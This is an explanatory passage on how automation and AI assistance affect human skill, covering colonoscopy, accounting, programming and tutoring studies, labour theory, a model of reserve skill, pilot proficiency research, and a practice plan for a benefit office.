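When an automated system fails, an operator who had little control over it often takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

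After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the three companies that had produced the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" and said that facial recognition had not failed. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective did investigate badly, but the chief chose to give detectives such an unreliable tool.

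When an operator is partly to blame for an accident, others who share the blame may not be held responsible. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver watched a television programme on a phone. American accident investigators faulted both the driver's inattention and Uber's failure to ensure that its drivers were paying attention, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

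How an organisation assigns blame also affects later decisions. Suppose an operator expects ten times as much trouble for a wrong override as for following a wrong output. To avoid trouble, the operator should override only when at least 91% sure that the system is wrong. If both mistakes brought equal trouble, 50% would be enough. Polish advisers, who worried about having to defend a change, were roughly in the position of the first operator. The Detroit detective learned only after the arrest that following the system can also bring punishment.

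A fairer investigation would establish who controlled each of the five conditions. If an adviser had three minutes for a ten-minute check, whoever set the caseload is largely responsible for the error. If the file lacked the fact that would have exposed the mistake, the people who designed the screen or kept the formula secret are responsible. If staff risked dismissal for disagreeing, the executives who set the target are responsible. Operators are responsible for not opening the file if they had the skill, time, information and freedom to correct the output.

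## Finding out whether staff gain or lose skill

An operator who could catch a system's errors in its first month may be better or worse at it two years later. Four kinds of change look alike in everyday results:

- Staff lose a skill they once had.
- New staff never acquire it, because the system does the work they would have learned from. Some medical educators call this "never-skilling".
- Staff exchange one skill for another, because they now practise a different part of the job.
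- Staff perform better with the system and exactly as before without it.

Deskilling includes both losing a skill and failing to acquire one. Upskilling, the opposite, is a gain in skill that remains when the system is off.

Suppose a benefit office tests caseworkers on 100 old claims with known answers, once before it introduces a fraud system and again a year later:

| Change | Correct alone, before | Correct alone, a year later | Correct with the system, a year later | Further comparison needed |
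|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the skill | 80 | 70 | 90 | |
| Never acquiring it (new starters) | 50 | 55 | 90 | New starters who learn without the system reach 75 |
| Exchanging it | 80 | 70 | 90 | Scores for interviewing claimants rise from 60 to 75 |
| Better only while assisted | 80 | 80 | 90 | |
| Upskilling | 80 | 86 | 90 | |

Staff get 90 claims right with the system in every row, so the office can't tell from its ordinary results which change has happened. It has to test people without the system. For new starters it also needs a comparison group, because a rise from 50 to 55 may be smaller than the rise other beginners achieve.

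Psychologists similarly distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is what remains later and in new conditions. One can rise while the other falls, because the parts of practice that feel hard, such as finding one's own mistake, often teach the most. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that AI companies' usage records cover millions of conversations but do not show what people can do afterwards. Experiments test this, but with about a thousand people at most.

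Asking staff whether they are losing skill can't replace testing them. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Those figures measure worry, and people can also lose a skill without worrying about it.

Replacing an old skill with a new one can turn out well. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade used to fear that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, Chehade thinks surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery. Until the new methods could do that, patients still needed surgeons with the old skill.

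### Fewer adenomas found in Poland

The best-known clinical evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. In late 2021 they introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of their work is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. The centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the software arrived.

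Before AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found one in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without it (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, or 39 more than they did. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

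The confidence interval allows for chance but not for other changes that winter, such as the mix of patients. The later group was slightly younger, which should lower detection, but included more men, which should raise it. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were 60 or older left the result almost unchanged. However, two age bands adjust only crudely for age, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

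Workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. Doctors search for adenomas mainly while withdrawing the endoscope, and the study has no record of how long withdrawal took. If doctors hurried, they could have missed more adenomas without losing any skill.

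The doctors also knew when the software was off. They may have searched less carefully on those days because they were used to waiting for its marks. Their effort would then have dropped while their ability to recognise an adenoma stayed intact. This would harm patients just as much, but a reminder might correct reduced effort, whereas lost skill needs retraining.

Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, fell by 12 percentage points, while the two that started near 22% fell less. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. Those five doctors account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections, so the average fall is a poor guide to how much a typical doctor's rate changed.

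Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which adds to the doubt because this is also below the 28.4% they had achieved alone beforehand. Either they had lost more skill than the software made up for, or something else lowered detection in all examinations that winter. If the loss of skill is real, it also affects how to read trials of the software, because 25.3% looks like a benefit of AI when compared with 22.4%, even though it is a decline from the original 28.4%.

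A comparison with centres that had not yet introduced AI would have helped. If detection had fallen from 28% to 25% there during the same months, about half of the six-point fall would have had some other cause. An organisation can make this comparison by introducing a system at some sites a few months before others. It also needs about 800 examinations in each period to detect a six-point fall reliably. If one doctor does 50 examinations in a period, the margin of error on that period's rate is about 12 points either way, so a manager could not tell a real decline from chance.

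In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that the doctors may have been gaining some skills while losing others. With software detecting polyps, they might pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. The study did not measure those other skills, so this is conjecture. The letter writers recommended that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question. In a 2026 review, Sánchez found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

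### Three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, reported a longer study that followed doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023 and found no decline. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the analysis compared 2,356 examinations with it and 2,356 without it, matched so that the patients were similar. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the software arrived kept improving in the rooms without it. Those with lower rates showed no significant change.

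Three years is a better test of lasting effects than three months, but the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a non-randomised study of 53 doctors. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software and that the study did not cover beginners. The editorial also says that detection in Poland fell especially among less experienced doctors, but every doctor in that study was experienced. In both countries the doctors regularly worked without AI, so neither study shows what happens where the software is always on.

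*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that in the Japanese data, doctors also found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm and above, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in the rooms without AI. The software may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones, or the patients may have differed despite the matching.

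The usual measure counts a patient with one 2 mm adenoma the same as a patient with a large and dangerous one. Doctors could therefore improve their score while getting worse at finding dangerous adenomas. In Poland the score fell, but the number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed at about 0.06. Before an organisation tests for lost skill, it has to decide which mistakes it most wants staff to avoid and include enough cases where they could make those mistakes.

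### Accountants without their software

Deskilling can stay hidden as long as the system works. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a firm that had automated its fixed-asset accounting, the routine work of recording what buildings, vehicles and machines are worth as they age. In the simplest case, a €50,000 machine with a five-year life loses €10,000 in value each year, but sales and repairs complicate the calculation.

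The firm withdrew the software during a major reorganisation. Its accountants then could not complete the work, which caused serious problems for clients, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, explain how this happened. As the accountants relied more on the software, both they and the firm became complacent. They paid less attention to what the task involved, to maintaining their competence and to checking the results. As their knowledge faded, they had more reason to rely on the software. The researchers add that workers and managers may both fail to notice such a loss.

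Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had left the team unprepared. That view is defensible. If the software saved 40 hours a month for six years and the staff then needed 500 hours to relearn the work, the firm would still have saved almost 2,400 hours, though its clients might not have agreed that the software was worth it. The mistake was to withdraw the software without first checking whether anyone could do the work by hand.

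A case study of one firm cannot show how common such losses are. No one tested the accountants before the software arrived, so it is difficult to tell whether they forgot the method or never learned it. This matters for retraining, because someone who once knew the method can probably relearn it faster than a colleague who has only used the software can learn it.

### Fifty-two programmers and a new library

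Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire a skill when AI helps them with the work. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They gave the programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio and told them to work as fast as possible. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. All of the programmers then took a quiz without AI.

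The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The widest gap was in questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which is the skill a programmer needs to check code that AI has written. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them this skill. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all 26 people in the AI group finished the second task, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

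From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
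| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The 86% comes from just two people. People chose their own way of working, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener or better programmers to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) likewise says that the average difference between the AI group and the others is causal, but the comparison between ways of using AI is only descriptive.

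Participants took the quiz immediately after working for an hour or less, so the trial cannot show whether the gap would last or whether the AI group would catch up after a month of using Trio. Shen did the research in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The result goes against the company's commercial interest in coding assistants.

An employer who emails staff a quiz and asks them not to use AI will learn very little about their unaided skill, because some are likely to use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it. After stricter instructions, about 25% still did, and Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings.

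### Giving up sooner

People may also do worse without AI because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 online participants. In each, one group solved problems with a GPT-5 sidebar that could give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone, with the option to skip any of them without penalty.

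| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the difference because the researchers dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, the researchers tested participants before giving anyone the AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant in the second experiment, though it was in the reading experiment.

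Skipped problems explain only part of the result. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the fraction problems they attempted, while the others solved about 83%. People don't forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the AI group had probably missed some practice and also become less willing to make an effort.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used AI mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of problems alone, compared with 76% among people who had asked for hints and 77% among those who never had AI. All three groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, which makes it less likely that the people who sought answers were weaker to begin with, although they may still have been less motivated.

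Participants earned the same however many problems they solved, while a caseworker who gives up on a claim has to answer for it. The experiments also ended minutes after participants lost access to the AI. A trial by Barcaui (2025), which Fan describes, provides some evidence of longer effects. Among 120 participants, those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied in the traditional way.

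### When people keep the gains

Using AI can also leave people better at working alone. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of customer support staff by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. An AI system suggested replies while staff chatted with customers, which helped them resolve about 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled staff improved by 36%, while the most skilled did not get faster.

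The software sometimes failed for minutes or hours, which let the economists measure how staff performed without it. Staff who had used the system for only a month were hardly quicker during these outages than they had been before it arrived. After three months, they were clearly quicker. The improvement appeared among staff who had followed the software's suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

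These estimates are imprecise, because outages were rare and the chats during them may have been unusual. They also measure speed, and a quick chat does not always solve the customer's problem. Still, any organisation with outage records can make the same comparison at almost no cost.

Studies of professional training often measure how well people perform with AI rather than whether they gain or lose skill. *Upskilling or deskilling?*, published in *Insights into Imaging* in January 2025, had eight radiology residents score lung damage on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, with and without AI. Their scores were more accurate with AI. That improvement could come from any row of the benefit-office table, so it counts as upskilling only if the residents also score better alone afterwards.

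A trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Fan summarises, provides the clearest comparison of designs. It involved about 1,000 high-school mathematics students in three groups. One group practised with a GPT-4 tutor that gave answers on request, another used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions, and the third had no AI.

| | Practice with the tutor | Later exam without it |
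|---|---|---|
| Tutor that gave answers | 48% better than without AI | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% better | No detectable difference |

A school that judged the tutors by practice results alone would have approved both. Students who used the hint-giving tutor avoided the harm, but they did not do measurably better on the exam, even though the tutor more than doubled their practice scores. In another trial that Fan describes, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found a lasting gain. Among 211 people tested under supervision, those who had been able to use an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without it, and most of the advantage remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

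### What separates gains from losses

In most of these studies, people learned more when they did the thinking themselves and used AI to explain, give hints or check their work. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because, as Fan notes, researchers have randomly assigned people to different kinds of tool but not to different ways of thinking while using them. Someone can read a hint passively or examine a ready-made answer critically.

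The support staff are an exception, since those who followed the AI's suggestions most closely learned the most. Each suggestion was an example of the skill itself, a good reply to a customer, and staff had to read it before sending it. They also saw within seconds how the customer reacted. A programmer, by contrast, can paste in working code and finish the task without reading the code or learning why it works.

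Learners can be given too little help. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, also in Fan's review, some received specific directions for improving their work, some received only questions to reflect on, and some received both. Students given both revised their work in 27.5% of cases, compared with 12.1% for students given only questions. Beginners often did not know how to act on a question.

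AI can also comment on a person's attempt at a task instead of doing the task for them. Fan describes a trial with 968 people who practised responding with empathy while AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

None of these experiments involved staff who handle alerts, so applying them to a fraud team takes some guesswork. A system that shows only "score 82, investigate" gives a caseworker little to learn from. A better version would first have the caseworker mark anything suspicious, then show which entries had raised the score, and later report what the investigation found. If this added two minutes per claim and the office did it for 20 of its 200 weekly claims, it would take 40 minutes a week. Offices probably leave out the last step most often, because the investigation ends weeks later in another department.

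### Who ends up with the knowledge

Skill also gives workers power, because an employer depends on people who know how to do something that others do not. Harry Braverman, a coppersmith before he went into publishing, made this idea central to *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that employers use machines to take knowledge of the job away from workers.

In this account, a craftsman who alone understands a job can influence its pace and price. Managers therefore study the work, move the knowledge into a planning office and leave workers to carry out instructions. They can then divide the job into simple parts and pay less for most of them. Machinery makes the division permanent. A machinist who once decided how to cut the metal now loads and watches a machine tool that follows a program someone else wrote.

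Critics of Braverman objected that employers do not always want to deskill workers and cannot always do so. Andrew Friedman, in *Industry and Labour* (1977), pointed out that managers often leave skilled workers some freedom because they need their cooperation. Workers also resist, and in some factories machinists came to write or edit the programs for their machines. Critics also objected that Braverman looked mainly at jobs that lost skill. Writing the programs is skilled work too, so average skill in an economy can rise while machinists lose theirs. They also thought he idealised the past, when most workers were not craftsmen.

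Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes managers as having more of a choice. Zuboff studied paper mills and offices that were introducing computers. Mill workers who had judged pulp by its look and feel moved to control rooms, where they read figures on screens. The computers could "automate", replacing the workers' judgement, or "informate", Zuboff's word for producing new information that people could use to learn about the work. Workers who learned to reason from the figures could understand the whole process better than before. To do so, they needed training, access to the data and permission to act on it, but many managers were reluctant to share knowledge that their own authority depended on.

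The main objection to Zuboff is that her argument relies too much on managers' goodwill. As Braverman argued, a manager under pressure to cut costs may choose a cheaper, less skilled workforce whatever the technology allows. Employers can also give workers more information and responsibility without more pay or authority, and workers who lose their jobs gain no skills from the new technology. Managers can use the same data to watch their staff more closely, a danger Zuboff discussed at length.

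The customer support study fits both arguments. The AI was trained on past conversations, including those of the best staff. Beginners who used it picked up the best staff's methods and became more skilled. The best staff got no faster, and their customers became slightly less satisfied. They also became easier to replace, because the company now had a copy of much of what had made them valuable. Testing them without the AI would not show this loss, since they could still do everything they did before.

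Polish job-centre advisers could learn nothing from the scoring formula because it was secret. A benefit office could instead show its caseworkers how the score works and how earlier cases turned out, and let them propose changes to the threshold. The caseworkers could then learn from thousands of claims, more than any one of them would handle alone, and use what they learned to challenge the system.

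## Keeping enough skill to take over when the system fails

Testing staff without the system shows how much skill they have. The organisation still has to decide how much skill they need, because practice takes time from other work and not every skill is worth the time.

### Deciding which skills to keep

How much skill operators need to keep depends on how long the work can wait when the system fails. If facial recognition software fails, a police force can call off the deployment, so it doesn't need officers who could recognise 16,000 wanted people from memory. A benefit office can hold new claims for a few days but not for a month, because claimants have rent to pay. The crew of an airliner has to take over immediately.

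For each task, a manager can write the requirement as one sentence that states the acceptable level of error, the length of the outage and the help that will end it. A requirement for fraud checks might read, "For up to ten working days, until the supplier restores the system, caseworkers must find at least 60% of frauds over £5,000 while flagging no more than one honest claim in five." A plan that contains only "experienced staff will take over" is too vague to test.

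Sometimes an organisation doesn't need to keep staff who can take over from the system. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Li Gan and Eric Gan point out that a second automated check may be good enough, that some organisations can safely postpone decisions or suspend a service, and that outside experts may arrive in time. The firm whose accountants could no longer do fixed-asset accounting could have safely given up the skill if it had hired another firm to do the work before withdrawing its software.

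A backup system is little help if it relies on the same faulty database as the main one. Staff who cannot do a task alone will also find it hard to tell when the system has done it badly, so an organisation that lets its staff lose a skill should expect fewer useful overrides. This matters little if an audit has already shown that overrides were not improving decisions.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

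Gan and Gan's model, published in September 2026, describes an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. An example is a team that reviews software changes after a program has scanned them. The model measures the ability to tell errors from sound work by d′, the measure from signal detection theory. If sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add up:

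d′² = basic evidence + human skill + automated checker

Basic evidence is what people without special training can see, and the model sets it at 0.25. The organisation accepts false alerts on 5% of sound work, which gives

detection rate = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below the number in brackets.

Under these formulas, a better checker makes staff skill less valuable as long as the checker is working. Suppose staff have a skill of 5.12. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25, their skill raises detection from 47% to 87%. With a strong checker that contributes 16, it raises detection only from 99.1% to 99.9%. If the checker fails, the same skill raises detection from 13% to 75%.

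Skill fades by 15% per period in the model, and practice and training replace it from the next period. The organisation chooses the amounts that minimise the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors. After a long spell without failures, it ends up as follows:

| Checker's contribution | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill kept | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
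|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | none | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In this model, where nobody is careless, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors over many periods, and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During outages, however, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%. Optimising for the average gives little weight to rare periods such as outages, even if they worry the organisation most.

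### How far to trust the calculation

The percentages in the table come from a calculation with made-up inputs, and no one has observed them in a real organisation. The general result, that better checkers lead to weaker reserves, depends on a few assumptions that a manager can examine.

The model's most important assumption is that skill and the checker can substitute for each other. If experts get more out of the checker than novices do, a better checker could make skill more valuable and give the organisation reason to keep more of it. Evidence from radiology is mixed. In the experiment on brain aneurysms, software enabled inexperienced readers to find every real aneurysm, which fits the assumption, but only the most experienced readers were unaffected by its false marks. An organisation can test this by measuring its own staff's performance with and without the checker. If the checker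 adds more to d′² for skilled people than for unskilled ones, the model's main result may not apply.

In the model, the checker is also out of action in 20% of periods, which would be a lot for most office software. The result does not depend on this high figure, because rarer outages would give a cost-minimising organisation even less reason to keep skill. Other assumptions make the model optimistic: everyone recognises a failure at once, errors are no more common during outages, and managers foresee the loss of skill. At the accounting firm, by contrast, managers became complacent along with their staff.

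The organisation in the table also bears all the harm that its missed errors cause. If it bore only 30% of that harm and used the middle checker, it would detect 23% of errors when the checker first failed, instead of 50%. Public offices may be closer to this case, since much of the harm from their mistakes falls on claimants.

The fall in unassisted detection at the Polish endoscopy centres is consistent with the model but does not show that lost practice was the cause. Gan and Gan propose a trial that could test this explanation. Teams would receive a checker in random order and take repeated tests without it. Some teams, chosen at random, would also get extra training to replace the lost practice. If unassisted detection fell only in teams without the extra training, lost practice would be the likely explanation.

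### What a minimum level costs

An organisation can require a minimum level of detection during any outage and still keep its costs as low as that requirement allows. In the illustration, the combined cost of errors, practice and training falls from 1.835 units per period with the weakest checker to 0.701 with the best. Requiring at least 50% detection whenever the best checker fails adds 0.106, or about 15%, so the organisation would still keep about nine-tenths of the saving from the better checker.

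Another practical advantage of a minimum skill level is that managers can set it without knowing how often the system will fail. A new system hasn't run long enough for them to know that.

### Training that arrives too late

Retraining staff after a failure does not improve the decisions they make before the training takes effect. Suppose they need a skill level of 1, lose 10% of their skill each month, and cannot benefit from new training until four months after the failure. A team that starts at 1 falls to 0.90 in the second month, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth. To still be at 1 in the fourth month, it has to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. If the training took eight months to take effect, the team would have to start at 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09.

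Detection falls less than skill does, but the drop still matters. In the model, a team needs a skill of 8.31 to detect 90% of errors without the checker at a false alert rate of 5%. A team that started at that level would drop to 6.06 after three months and would detect about 81% of errors.

Training already under way reduces the reserve a team needs. If enough trainees finish each month to add 0.1 to the team's skill, a team at 1 stays at 1. The calculation also assumes that staff regain no skill by doing the work by hand during the outage, which is probably too pessimistic for a job they do all day.

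The 10% rate is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic. An organisation can estimate its own rate by retesting people after a period with little practice, but it needs many test cases. A test with 100 real errors and 100 clean cases estimates d′² with a standard error of about 0.8 for a team like the middle one in the table. That team loses only 0.37 per period if it stops practising, so the organisation would have to test over longer intervals or combine results from several teams.

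### Accepting more false alerts during an outage

Staff can find more errors straight away by flagging cases on weaker evidence. If the organisation with the best checker accepts false alerts on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, its staff detect 50.6% of errors at the start of an outage, up from 21.5%.

Suppose 1,000 software changes include ten with serious errors. At the stricter setting, staff find about two of the ten and wrongly flag about 50 others. At the looser setting, they find about five and wrongly flag 198, so each extra error found brings about 50 more false alerts. That may be acceptable if a flag only delays a change until the checker is working again, but it is much harder to justify if a flag stops someone's benefit payments.

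### Which skills pilots lose

Aviation has some of the most direct evidence on which skills fade under automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had trained thoroughly in flying by hand, but most now rarely flew without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows them which way to steer.

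The 16 pilots' ability to read instruments and handle the controls had held up fairly well, but their navigation was worse. Without the flight computer and its map, only one of them completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Most could still tune the older radio equipment and fly to a beacon, but they made mistakes when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next.

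Pilots also noticed instrument failures more reliably than they dealt with them. All 16 commented on a faulty altimeter, but 12 kept following it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed indicators gave false readings, 15 pilots triggered a stall warning, and eight triggered at least four. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest this practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

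Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Following the automation's work closely may therefore help preserve skill, but less able pilots may also be more inclined to let their attention drift. The study had only 16 volunteers and no earlier test of their skill, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost.

Hand-flying skill can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, without the flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. These results are compatible with the 747 study, which counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude, whereas a hand-flown approach reveals small ones.

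A related study gives an idea of how much practice is too little. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers:

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average flying experience | 15,020 hours | 3,374 hours |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
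| Outside the licensing limits on the approach | 7 of 27 | 2 of 30 |

The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference. But long experience did not guarantee current skill.

Pilots can also overestimate their own skill. For *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. Their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the licensing standard of 4, although 80% said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

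For staff who handle alerts, working out what a file shows and what is missing from it is probably the nearest equivalent of navigation, while knowing which buttons to press is closer to handling the controls. If the comparison holds, an office that practises only its manual data-entry routine for outages is practising the skill that fades least.

### What practice rules count

Some regulators require operators to practise. The US federal regulation *Conditions of licenses* (eCFR) requires nuclear power plant operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Seven 8-hour shifts total 56 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant and all the handover procedures. All operators also take a yearly operating test and practise specified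 emergencies, in a simulator if necessary.

Airline pilots have a much lighter requirement. Under the eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, they must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days, and those made in an approved simulator count. A pilot who falls short must make three more, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure, while a check pilot watches. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* calls regaining recency in the simulator "a routine chore" for long-haul relief pilots.

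The American minimum of three landings in 90 days is a low requirement. The long-haul captains in the simulator study, who worked for a European airline, averaged 3.4 landings a month, more than three times that minimum, yet a quarter of them flew outside the licensing limits. The nuclear rules are stronger because they combine regular work with a test and a supervised return, but operators still get little practice diagnosing faults on a quiet shift.

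Manual flying practice between take-off and landing is mostly recommended rather than required. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had found an increase in manual handling errors, and in *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) it encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had not determined whether pilots were flying by hand more often. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of the two that discouraged it allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers admitted that their pilots rarely if ever flew in such environments. An examiner told the auditors that most pilots turn on the autopilot as soon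 as they can during graded checks, which makes errors less likely but shows the examiner less of their manual flying.

The FAA said its new training rules, which include manually flown arrivals and departures, would address the problem. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number, and leaves the captain to decide when to fly by hand. This is sensible, since a pilot who is short of hours at the end of the month might fly by hand in bad weather. But an airline without a quota needs another way to find out whether its pilots practise enough, and a realistic test is the obvious one. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill, and recommends adding unexpected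 ones.

### A procedure for an office

Suppose a benefit office has ten caseworkers, each of whom checks 40 claims a day with its fraud system and 25 without it. The office could maintain their skill as follows:

| Measure | Cost | How it becomes a formality | How to prevent that |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unaided day per caseworker each month | 150 fewer claims a month, under 2% of output | Staff save easy claims for that day | Assign claims at random |
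| Half a day of simulation each quarter | 40 staff hours, plus the trainer's preparation | The same failure comes up every time | Use new failures, including plausible wrong scores |
| A blind test twice a year, 20 claims per person | About eight working days per test | Staff recognise old cases, or flag everything | Use new cases and count false alerts |
| A minimum detection level | Supervision and extra practice after a poor result | Managers lower the level when the team fails | Have someone outside the team set it |
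| An outage plan with a yearly one-day drill | 150 claims finish late | Managers announce the date and pick the best staff | Choose the day and the staff at random |

On an unaided day, the system can keep running but show its scores only after the caseworker has decided. The office still gets the system's detections, and caseworkers find out what they missed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating the people who oversee AI agents. An office could likewise rotate unaided days among caseworkers so that a few enthusiasts don't get all the practice.

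The blind test produces 200 judgements across the team. If half the claims are fraudulent and staff find half of those, the margin of error on the detection rate is about ten percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a team that detects 50% of frauds from one that detects 75%, but not to rank ten caseworkers who have each seen ten frauds. A caseworker who does badly should get a longer individual test before anyone draws conclusions. If the whole team falls below the minimum, the office can add unaided days and should plan to postpone more decisions during any outage before the next test.

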